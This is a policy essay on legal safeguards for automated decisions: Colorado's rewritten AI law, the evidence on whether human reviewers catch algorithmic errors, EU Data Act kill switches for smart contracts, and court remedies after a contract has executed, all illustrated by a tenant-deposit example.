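On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act with a narrower law. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* explains that the old law imposed broad duties to govern AI systems and assess their impact, while the new one focuses on what a company must tell people and do for them after an unfavourable decision.

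The new law is wider than California's in one respect, because it covers technology that helps a human decide, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company can't avoid the law just by having an employee make the final decision.

The company must give notice that it uses the technology. If the outcome is adverse, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights. The person can then ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data and have a human reconsider the decision.

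The right to correction covers facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A moisture reading of 78% caused by steam is a factual error that a tenant could ask to have corrected. If an image classifier rated the wall 82% likely to be damaged, that would be a score, so the tenant would have to rely on the human review.

Colorado's definition of human review requires the reviewer to have the authority to override the decision and the training to conduct the review. The reviewer must understand the output's main factors and limitations, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not "default to the system output". For the deposit, the reviewer would presumably have to look at photographs of the wall or visit it, and only rereading the sensor's report would not be enough.

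However, the company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define. A letting agency could hardly argue that a €40 visit is unreasonable when €1,200 is at stake. A company that makes a million small decisions a year has a stronger argument, although those are the decisions it is most likely to automate. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, and much will depend on whether they establish who has to prove that a review would be too expensive.

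The Denver tenant is more likely to be covered than the one in Los Angeles. Colorado's law applies to decisions that relate to the provision of certain services or access to them, including "the lease or purchase of residential real estate." A deposit dispute arises from a lease, but the landlord could answer that the tenant received everything the lease provided and lost only the deposit, not access to housing. The law also excludes narrow procedural tasks, but this exclusion probably doesn't help a landlord whose code determines the whole outcome.

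Colorado's law covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A self-employed ride-hailing driver whom software suspends for suspected fraud could therefore fall outside the law for both reasons.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so the tenant cannot sue over the agency's refusal of a review. The tenant can still sue under the lease or the state's deposit rules, because the law leaves existing rights untouched. If a violation can be fixed, the company usually gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can act. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

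### The challenge in federal court

Colorado's law may not be effectively enforced for some time after it begins. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued over the state's original AI Act, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. In December 2025, the president had ordered the department to set up a task force to litigate over AI laws.

On 27 April, the court entered an order, agreed between the parties, that stops the attorney general from investigating or penalising certain violations of either the original law or its replacement. According to *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (Legal 500, 2026), the challengers have 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. The order protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The state had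 scheduled a public hearing on the rules for 26 October, and rulemaking was still under way on 10 November.

If Colorado adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, the request could come as late as 29 January, and the court will then need time to decide. The order does not invalidate the law, so companies will have to comply from the start date unless the litigation delays it. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a company that refuses a review in January may never be penalized for it.

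### Is it enough to review only the cases people complain about?

Supporters of permissive rules point to speed, consistency and the volume of decisions that software can handle. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* adds that the British government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles for business. Cost is also a good argument for permissive rules, because people who complain are more likely than others to have suffered an error.

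Suppose that deposit contracts pay 10,000 landlords a year. As in the earlier example, 8% of the payouts are wrong, a review costs €40 and a reviewer catches 75% of the errors. Reviewing every payout costs €400,000 and corrects 600 errors, at about €667 per correction. If the agency instead reviews cases only on request, and 30% of the wronged tenants and 2% of the others ask, it carries out 424 reviews for about €17,000 and corrects 180 errors, at about €94 per correction.

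Review on request is the cheaper way to correct an error, but it leaves 620 tenants without their money instead of 200. The extra 420 tenants have lost €504,000 in total. Checking every case would cost €383,000 more, so on these figures it would be worthwhile, provided reviewers rarely reversed correct payouts.

The result depends heavily on the share of wronged tenants who ask, and that share may be low if people don't know software made the decision. Sometimes the organisation doesn't know either. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to about 30 employers about automated recruitment. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that employers did not realise this. An employer who believes a person is deciding has no reason to tell a rejected applicant about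 the right to human intervention.

The UK Act requires police to review some automated decisions even if the suspect doesn't ask. A police force may withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. Parliament could have required the same of businesses for decisions above a certain value. The cost would have fallen mainly on the businesses that automate the most.

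People who do ask for a review may also need help if the organisation ignores them. In June 2026, critics threatened the ICO with legal action and accused it of ignoring thousands of complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The London tenant could at least go to court without the regulator, but a Denver tenant whose request for review went unanswered would depend on the attorney general choosing to act over a single deposit.

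## Does human review correct automated errors?

Even if the letting agency agrees to have a person review the payout, the tenant still depends on that person noticing that the sensor was wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents and concluded that they assume people can oversee algorithms but cite no evidence for this. Only seven require the oversight to be "meaningful", and none of the seven defines the word.

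Green concluded from the research available at the time that people followed wrong advice and overruled good advice, and that explanations could make them trust a system more even when it was mistaken. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Later evidence is more mixed, and many of the results depend on whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

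### Judges and risk scores

The best field evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an arrested person may go home before trial and on what terms. Many courts give the judge a risk score, usually from a simple statistical formula rather than modern AI. The judge decides before anything takes effect but, like a reviewer, has to work out when to trust the score.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. This formula uses nine facts about a defendant's age and record to help produce a recommendation of either cash bail or release without payment. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they did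 not, so the high rate of agreement is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Seeing the recommendation did not make their decisions more accurate. Using the formula alone would have produced worse decisions, largely because more people who would have caused no trouble would have faced cash bail.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that about 90% of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its pretrial release recommendations. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it rated low-risk and 54% of those it rated high-risk, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved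 by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose whom to override no better than chance.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. *Man and Machine*, a review of this research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), points out that the sample had only 62 judges, so that is about six people. These judges treated the facts that the algorithm also had much as their colleagues did, and their advantage seems to have come from facts it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or ability to pay. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

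The two studies differ on whether a formula outperforms a judge, but they made different comparisons. The Dane County formula did badly partly because it was harsher than the judges, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their formula could not do worse for that reason.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that judges often override them. They see little sign of over-reliance, and in one study the scores' influence faded over time. Poor overrides therefore seem to be a bigger problem among judges than deference. But judges are used to overruling people, and a junior employee at a letting agency may be more likely to defer to the software.

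### How many mistakes do reviewers catch?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results where the experiment had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

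*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an older review by the same researchers, found a gap of 0.23. It mostly covered earlier kinds of AI. Combinations did better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger one, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Results vary so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. Still, they suggest that a reviewer who can inspect the wall will improve on the sensor, but may not if they only reread the sensor's log.

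A more direct test is to plant errors in AI output and count how many the reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In a 2025 study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors.

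Reviewers can also abandon a correct opinion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI and moved their estimate across the researchers' 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and created 38 new ones.

Courts miss errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a filing that cited invented cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial judge caught them, and the judge relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside.

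### What weak review costs

In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who caught 75% of the wrong deposit payouts saved €72 per case, and each review cost €40. A reviewer who catches only 10% saves 0.08 × 0.10 × €1,200 = €9.60 per case, which is €30.40 less than the review costs. The break-even catch rate is about 42%, which the experts who checked the teaching videos would just exceed and the physicians would not reach.

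That assumes the reviewer never reverses a correct payout. If *c* is the share of wrong payouts that the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct payouts that the reviewer wrongly reverses, the net gain per case in euros is

1,200 × (0.08*c* − 0.92*f*) − 40.

False alarms matter so much because 92% of the payouts are correct. At the rates from the teaching videos, a reviewer would catch 44% of the errors and wrongly reverse 10% of the correct payouts. Out of 10,000 payouts, the reviewer would correct 352 and wrongly reverse 920, for an average loss of about €108 per review. Even if a reviewer caught every error, the reviews would be worthwhile only if they wrongly reversed no more than about 5% of the correct payouts. Someone who had to order a refund might be more cautious than an expert marking disagreement on a form, but would probably also catch fewer errors.

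### How many people complain, and how many win?

So far the reviewer has checked every payout, but many of the laws described earlier provide for review only when somebody asks. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, for example, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

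The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions at least in part in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the largest platforms' own reports. The rate was 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

These complaints are numerous, but they concern a small share of all decisions. Platforms reported more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026). If the second half was similar, users contested about 0.7% of decisions, even counting 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not disclose the outcomes. Many of the nine billion decisions were presumably trivial, like the removal of spam. But in *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta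 (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions and found that software enforces most of them by itself, so a complaint may be the first time a person looks at the case.

Very few users go on to an outside dispute body. The tally recorded 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided. Lack of awareness is probably one reason. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024 and more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026. Hughes runs the centre and has an interest in its growth. But the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, also lists the way platforms tell users about this option as one of the system's problems.

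### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who complain are more likely than others to have suffered a mistake, so a reversal rate of 39% doesn't mean that platforms get 39% of their decisions wrong. In the earlier example, 424 of 10,000 tenants asked for a review, and 240 of them had wrongly lost money. A reviewer who catches 75% of the errors reverses 180 payouts, or 42% of those reviewed, although only 8% of all payouts were wrong. A reviewer who catches 10% reverses 24, or about 6%. The software makes the same errors in both cases, but the careless reviewer makes it look much more accurate. YouTube's low reversal rate could therefore mean that its first decisions are good or that its reviews are superficial.

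Some reversals happen without anyone finding a mistake. According to its first report, Appeals Centre Europe overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions (MLex, *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds*, 2025). But it overturned some of these because the platform never sent the content for review (Jahangir, *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*). Where the centre did see the content, it overturned about two-thirds of decisions on restricted goods and more than half of those on adult nudity (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2025).

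The rate also depends on what an organisation counts. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, gives a 43% approval rate for appeals, but a fifth of the appeals were duplicates. Without the duplicates, the rate is 52%.

Measuring accuracy would require checking a random sample of all decisions, including uncontested ones, against better evidence than the software had. Michigan's re-examination of its fraud cases came much closer to this than the platform figures did. Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives the example of fairness in hiring, where an employer's overseer and the software's provider may define a fair result differently. It is then hard to prove that the overseer made a mistake, let alone that automation bias caused it. Physical facts, such as damage to a wall, are easier to verify because someone can inspect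 them.

### Why contested cases are different

A reviewer who does more harm than good when checking every case can still be useful when checking only the cases that people contest. The table shows the net result for 10,000 deposit payouts, adding €1,200 for each error corrected and subtracting €1,200 for each correct payout reversed and €40 for each review.

| Errors caught | Correct payouts reversed | All 10,000 reviewed | Only the 424 requests reviewed |
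| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0% | gain of €320,000 | gain of €199,000 |
| 10% | 0% | loss of €304,000 | gain of €12,000 |
| 44% | 10% | loss of €1,082,000 | gain of €88,000 |

The reviewer in the last row is not very accurate, but reviewing the requests is still worthwhile because 57% of them are justified. However, this reviewer corrects only about 106 of the 800 wrong payouts and never sees most of the others. So the earlier conclusion that the agency should check every payout holds only if its reviewers are good.

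The table also understates the case for review on request because it assumes that a complaint only identifies which file to review. A tenant who contests the payout can send a photograph of the dry wall or explain that someone was in the shower at the time. An employee who routinely signs off payouts doesn't see this evidence. The six or so judges who outperformed the algorithm in the bail study seem to have used facts it lacked, which is indirect evidence that such facts help. In Michigan, workers could have explained when they had lost their jobs and corrected the software's wrong guesses.

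The prospect of outside review may also improve the first decision. In a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that participants playing platforms made more accurate decisions when users could go to an outside body. In the game, the body's ruling was binding, and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won. Under the Digital Services Act, rulings are non-binding, and competition between dispute bodies has pushed users' fees to zero. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms, which pay for the disputes, but they are right that nobody has shown that the experiment's result carries over to the free, non-binding system. A refundable fee would discourage weak complaints, but also some valid ones from users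 who are short of money.

### Why reviewers fail, and what helps

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The agency could have its employee look at photographs of the wall and write down a conclusion before opening the sensor's report. Explanations are a less reliable remedy, because they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone but can otherwise increase reliance. In a randomised study described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

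How the software presents its result also matters. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that judges changed their bail decisions when they received a recommendation along with the same risk prediction. This suggests that the agency's employee should see the moisture reading rather than the word "damage".

The evidence that training helps is weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the odds of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks were about 60% lower for respondents from the US military academy at West Point than for the general public. But the academy selects its students, so its training may not explain the difference. Green cites older studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

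The experts who examined tissue samples gave in to wrong advice about as often under time pressure as without it, but their errors were larger when they were short of time. Hiring more reviewers would ease the pressure, and better tools can also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking claims that a court may grant because the defendant never replied. The assistant linked its findings to passages in the file. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 6%, they needed over 25% less time per requirement, and they made 62% fewer errors about the balance on the debt. The assistant probably helped because reviewers could quickly check each finding against the source.

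Missing information is probably the easiest cause to fix, because often all that is needed is a rule requiring the organisation to hand over the file and accept new evidence. South Africa's grant appeals lacked the requirement to accept new evidence. The Commission's study of the outside dispute bodies also lists the exchange of case information as a problem, and even a skilled reviewer cannot assess a deleted post without receiving it.

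Reviewers can correct the software's errors only if they have the authority to overrule it. Every judge in the bail studies had that authority, but most of those in the mid-Atlantic city used it badly. A law that requires only the power to override may therefore do little for accuracy. The other improvements still depend on this power, because an employee who has spotted the steam must also be able to release the refund.

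The last cause is blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it. If the agency's employee gets into trouble for every mistaken refund but never for a mistaken refusal, the employee's safest course is to accept the sensor's reading.

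Pressure on reviewers alone doesn't seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that, just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon after the election.

Green would move the responsibility to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works and get public approval. Nobody has yet shown that this reduces errors, and a busy agency might treat it as paperwork. But the agency would at least have to say what effect the human reviewer has. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people should ask this whenever someone mentions a human in the loop.

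## Must a smart contract have a way to be stopped?

An employee who realises that steam set off the sensor can stop the €1,200 from going to the landlord only if the code lets somebody hold the payment. EU law does not generally require smart contracts to allow this. Article 36 of the Data Act, a regulation on access to data that has applied since 12 September 2025, requires a way to stop smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, but the EU will probably delete that article.

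Suppose the sensor's maker sells the moisture readings to an insurer, and a smart contract releases each month's readings when the insurer pays. Article 36 covers that contract, so it must have a stop function. Article 36 doesn't require one in the deposit contract, which takes a tenant's money because of the readings, since that contract carries out part of a lease.

### What Article 36 requires

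Article 36 of the Data Act, which DATUREX's *Art. 36 Data Act* reproduces, sets five requirements. One is "a very high degree of robustness", so that the contract avoids functional errors and outsiders cannot manipulate it. For example, if the sensor sends a blank reading, the code should reject it rather than charge the insurer.

Access control appears twice, once alongside robustness and once as a separate requirement that covers both the contract's code and its governance. The code might check that only the insurer's address can collect the readings. The governance rules must strictly control who can change such permissions, for instance by requiring two directors of the sensor company to approve a change.

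People call the requirement of safe termination and interruption the "kill switch". The contract must have a way to end its continued execution, and its code must include functions that can stop, interrupt or reset it, "in particular to avoid future accidental executions". Using these functions would stop next month's release of readings, but it wouldn't recall those the insurer already has. The article doesn't specify who may use the stop function, on what grounds or how quickly. A vendor could apparently keep the only key, ignore every request from the insurer and still comply.

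If someone terminates the contract, it must be possible to archive the transaction data, the logic and the code, so that an auditor can later establish what happened. A public blockchain already keeps the transactions and the bytecode, but it doesn't keep the human-readable source code unless somebody publishes it.

Finally, the code must be consistent with the data-sharing agreement. If the agreement entitles the insurer to monthly averages but the code releases minute-by-minute readings, which would show when the tenant showers, the smart contract fails this requirement.

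These duties fall on the vendor of the application that uses the smart contract or, if there is no vendor, on whoever deploys smart contracts for others as part of a trade, business or profession. The article does not seem to cover a company that writes a smart contract only for its own use.

The vendor assesses the contract and issues an EU declaration of conformity, which makes the vendor responsible for meeting the requirements. Article 36 doesn't call for an outside inspector. As under the AI Act, a contract that meets an official European standard would be presumed to comply. The Commission must ask the standards bodies to write one, and it may adopt its own specifications if they refuse or miss the deadline. Without a standard, vendors have to decide for themselves what "very high" robustness means and declare that their contracts meet it.

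The sentence that lists who is bound is badly drafted, but it is much more convincing to read it as covering only smart contracts for data-sharing agreements. The article's title refers to such agreements, and the consistency requirement makes sense only if such an agreement exists. Read in isolation, the sentence could cover the vendor of any application with a smart contract in it, because the words "to make data available" come only at the end, after the description of people who deploy contracts for others.

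### Ways to stop or change a contract

Programmers already have several ways to give people some control over a smart contract. None of these methods rewrites the ledger, and programmers generally have to build them in before the contract receives any money.

The simplest way to stop a smart contract is a pause function. Before each payment, the code checks whether a chosen key-holder, often the developer, has switched the contract off. A pause stops later payments but can't retrieve earlier ones, so it would have done little against the attacker who needed 30 seconds to exploit Moonwell's false price. It can also trap money. A landlord who held the switch could pause the contract the day before the tenancy ended and leave the tenant unable to collect the deposit. If the landlord then lost the key, the deposit might stay locked forever. A pause that expires after a fixed period would let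 the tenant collect the deposit in either case, provided the landlord can't keep renewing it.

An upgradeable proxy gives its administrator much more power. The tenant pays the deposit into one contract, the proxy, which holds the money but uses rules stored in a second contract. The administrator can switch the proxy to a new set of rules. If the programmer forgot to limit the deduction to the cost of the repair, an upgrade can fix this for future payouts, but it can't take €1,200 back from the landlord. The new rules could compensate the tenant from money still in the proxy, but that money might be other tenants' deposits. A dishonest administrator could also install rules that pay every deposit to the administrator. Reading the code before paying doesn't protect a tenant from this, because the administrator can change the rules afterwards.

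Keeping the money in one contract and the rules in another can also go wrong without any dishonesty by the administrator. In November 2017, hundreds of digital wallets built by the company Parity relied on a shared contract for their rules. Nobody had claimed ownership of that contract until a user did so and triggered a function that destroyed it. This left more than 500,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million, stuck in the wallets. A kill switch without access control caused the loss, and the wallets could not recover because they could not switch to a replacement contract.

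Shared control makes it harder for one person to misuse a pause or an upgrade. In the multisig version of the deposit contract, any two of the tenant, the landlord and the inspector can block a payment or agree on a different one, but they can't reverse a transfer once the money has left the contract. Two of them can also collude, which is a real risk if the landlord pays the inspector. If two of them lose their keys, nobody can move the money.

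The keys must also belong to people who are independent of each other. In 2022, attackers stole about $620 million from Ronin, a system for moving tokens between blockchains. A withdrawal needed five of nine keys, but one company held four and still had access to signatures from a fifth, so breaking into that company was enough. Signers also need to understand what they are approving. In February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer. They had signed a change to the wallet's logic that let attackers take about $1.5 billion.

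A time delay makes a smart contract publish a pending payment or upgrade and wait before carrying it out. The delay only helps if somebody can act on the notice, for example by cancelling the payment or withdrawing money before a hostile upgrade takes effect. It also slows down legitimate repairs. In 2021, an update to the lending service Compound caused it to hand out far too many reward tokens. Any correction required about a week of voting and waiting, during which users could claim tokens worth tens of millions of dollars.

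Escrow with a challenge period lets the parties stop a payment. The money stays in the contract after one side makes a claim, and the code pays only if the other side doesn't object in time. A party may miss the notice and object too late to prevent a wrong payment, or may object to every claim in order to delay payment. The code can't determine whether an objection is valid, so somebody still has to decide.

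### The deposit with a 14-day challenge period

A challenge period would suit the deposit well. Suppose the parties replace the original code with these rules:

- When the sensor reports damage, the landlord may claim a specific sum, up to €1,200, and the code notifies the tenant.
- If the tenant doesn't object within 14 days, the code pays the landlord that sum.
- If the tenant objects, the code freezes only the disputed sum, for no more than 60 days. During that time, the two of them can sign an agreement on how to divide it.
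- Neither side can freeze the same claim twice, and nobody can change the rules.

Suppose the landlord claims €500 for new plaster, leaving the other €700 undisputed. The tenant objects on the third day and sends a photograph of a dry wall. The landlord visits, finds no damage and signs the release, so the €500 goes back into the deposit.

The tenant gains time and no longer has to sue somebody who already has the money, but has to watch for notices. A tenant who spends three weeks in hospital could lose €500 without learning of the claim. The code can verify that it published a notice on the ledger, but not that the tenant read it, so the lease should also require a letter or an email.

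The landlord mainly loses time. At an interest rate of 4% a year, waiting 14 days for €1,200 costs €1.84, and a further 60 days costs €7.89. These amounts are small, although a landlord with a burst pipe may have to pay the plumber before the money arrives. The landlord still has security because the tenant can't spend the frozen money, and the cap prevents one objection from holding it up indefinitely.

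In the earlier example of 10,000 payouts, 424 tenants asked for a review, and the reviewer corrected 180 errors worth €216,000. If every payout were €1,200, the waiting period would cost about €18,400 in interest and the freezes about €3,300 more. If payment came first and review afterwards, those 180 tenants would depend on their landlords to return the money. On these figures, holding the money is worthwhile if more than about one in ten of those landlords would not return it. The calculation leaves out the expense of chasing a refund, which tenants who object in time also avoid.

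The hardest choice is what should happen if the 60 days run out without an agreement or a decision. If the code then pays the landlord, the landlord can refuse to negotiate. If the money returns to the deposit, a tenant who caused damage can object to the claim and wait. Returning it seems fairer, because the landlord is claiming the money and should have to prove the claim. But 60 days is too short for most court cases, and the tenancy may end in the meantime. The code would need an exception for a landlord who has started a case, and a person or an oracle would have to report the case to the contract. Whoever reports it would have some power over the money, if only to prolong the freeze.

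Making a contract easier to correct can also make it easier to abuse. A contract that nobody can alter protects the tenant from a dishonest agency and from a landlord who wants the deposit back early, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. An agency with an upgrade key could repair almost any fault in the code, but it could also take all the money. The challenge period gives each party much less power, but neither can fix the function that releases the money if it is faulty. For a €1,200 deposit, the challenge period seems the better choice, provided the code is short enough to test thoroughly. A service that manages thousands of deposits with complicated code has a stronger case for an upgrade key, with several independent holders and a delay long enough for tenants to leave before a change takes effect. A court can also order a key-holder to act.

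### Should the EU delete Article 36?

Blockchain businesses disliked the article before it became law. *EU's Data Act Final Draft Still Contains Controversial Smart Contract Kill Switch* (CoinDesk, July 2023) reported that lawmakers had largely ignored pleas from organisations linked to the Polygon, NEAR and Cardano blockchains. The industry feared that the rules could make most smart contracts unlawful. The article applies to far fewer than all smart contracts, which makes this objection less serious.

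On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting Article 36 in the same Digital Omnibus that would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of 29 May, kept the deletion. Its preamble cites the lack of harmonised standards, the lack of clear definitions for terms such as "robustness" and "access control", and an ambiguous conformity assessment that could impose disproportionate burdens. It also describes the termination requirement as "potentially incompatible" with decentralised or public blockchains built on immutable ledgers.

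Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supports the deletion in a policy paper and calls the provision "impracticable". The burden on companies is certainly a good argument for deletion. A small company has to certify its product against undefined terms, and a compulsory stop function creates a key that attackers will try to steal. The article also doesn't ensure that the person who needs the contract stopped can get it stopped.

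The argument about immutable ledgers is weaker. A pause function runs on Ethereum without altering any past transaction, and Article 36 is mainly about preventing future ones. The two conflict only when a contract is deliberately built without a key-holder or a rule for stopping it, and a vendor of data-sharing software could usually choose a different design. The article's unclear terms are a reason to write the standards it already provides for, but not necessarily to abolish its requirements.

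Few people seem to have defended Article 36 in public, and critics of the package have concentrated on personal data. noyb's *AI* (2026), for example, attacks the Council's October text because it would make it easier for companies to use personal data for AI. The best argument for keeping some version of the article is that a company that sells automated data sharing should be able to switch it off when it malfunctions. If the sensor's maker discovers that its contract is sending the insurer another tenant's readings, a stop function would let it prevent further leaks. Data protection law may require the maker to stop anyway, but the maker can't comply without the means to do so. A short rule stating who must be able to stop the contract, and how quickly, would serve this purpose better than the present list.

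Law firms have described the proposal differently. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, it would replace the existing obligation with compliance linked to harmonised standards. Taylor Wessing says it would remove the requirements. The legal text supports Taylor Wessing, because point 17 of the Council's May draft reads "Article 36 is deleted." This would also delete the paragraphs on standards, leaving no requirements to comply with.

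The Council had planned to agree its position in June but took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. It reached agreement on 21 October. Neither Lewis Silkin nor the Society for Computers & Law mentions smart contracts in its summary of that position. The deletion probably survived, since the Commission had proposed it and the May draft had kept it, but the lack of any mention in the two summaries is only weak evidence.

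Parliament's view is less clear. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) mentions additional oversight provisions for the Data Act but reports no position on Article 36. As of 10 November, Parliament as a whole had not agreed its position, and EU leaders aim to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. Vendors of data-sharing contracts must comply with Article 36 until any deletion takes effect.

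## What can a court do after a smart contract has executed?

Once the code has paid the landlord €1,200, a stop function no longer helps the tenant. A court can't realistically delete the payment from the ledger, but it can order the landlord to return the money in a second payment. When a court cancels a contract because of fraud, it tries to put both sides back where they started. In its 2021 advice on smart legal contracts, the Law Commission thought a court could often do this by ordering a second transaction, equal and opposite to the first.

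Courts give orders to people rather than changing the ledger themselves. A judge can order someone to pay compensation, transfer particular tokens, leave an account untouched until the trial, or use a key that controls a contract. Someone who ignores the order may lose property to a bailiff or, in serious cases, go to prison. So a claimant needs to find someone the court can reach who has either money or the necessary key.

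Hamblen expects most disputes to concern what happens after performance, because the code will usually have run before anyone notices a problem. A court can also "rectify" a contract, or correct its text to match what the parties agreed. Rectification is most useful if the parties spot the error before the code runs, or if the contract runs repeatedly. Correcting the threshold in the deposit contract would not by itself return the €1,200.

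### Whom to sue, and where

A tenant's lease names the landlord, but someone who has lost tokens to a stranger may have only the address of a digital wallet. English courts allow claims against "persons unknown" and can order a cryptocurrency exchange to reveal which customer received the tokens. Exchanges often have this information because anti-money-laundering rules require them to check customers' identities. A thief can avoid being identified this way by using a mixer, a service that pools many people's tokens and pays them out to new addresses.

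Tracing can fail even when the claimant finds an exchange to sue. Fabrizio D'Aloia, a fraud victim, followed stolen tokens to a wallet at a Thai exchange. The High Court in London rejected his claim against the exchange in 2024 because the evidence did not show that his tokens had arrived there. An investigator could easily charge more than €1,200 to attempt this, so a small claim against a stranger will usually end at tracing, the first step.

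The claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction, the authority to hear the case. A dispute over a flat in the EU normally goes to a court in the country where the flat is, even if the landlord lives in another member state. A theft from a blockchain is harder to locate because identical copies of the ledger exist in many countries. English judges have often looked to where the owner of the tokens lives. The Law Commission encouraged parties to choose a law and a court in their contract, which avoids arguments between them over jurisdiction but doesn't help a theft victim who has no contract with the thief. If the defendant's country won't enforce foreign judgments, the claimant may have to sue again there.

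### Freezing the money

A defendant can transfer tokens in seconds during a lawsuit that can take months, so a claimant may need interim relief, a temporary order that preserves the position until the case is decided. In England, a freezing order forbids a defendant to dispose of assets up to a certain value. The claimant must show a good arguable case and a real risk that the assets will disappear, and must usually promise to compensate the defendant if the order proves unjustified. The judge can hear the application before the defendant is notified, and the defendant can object afterwards.

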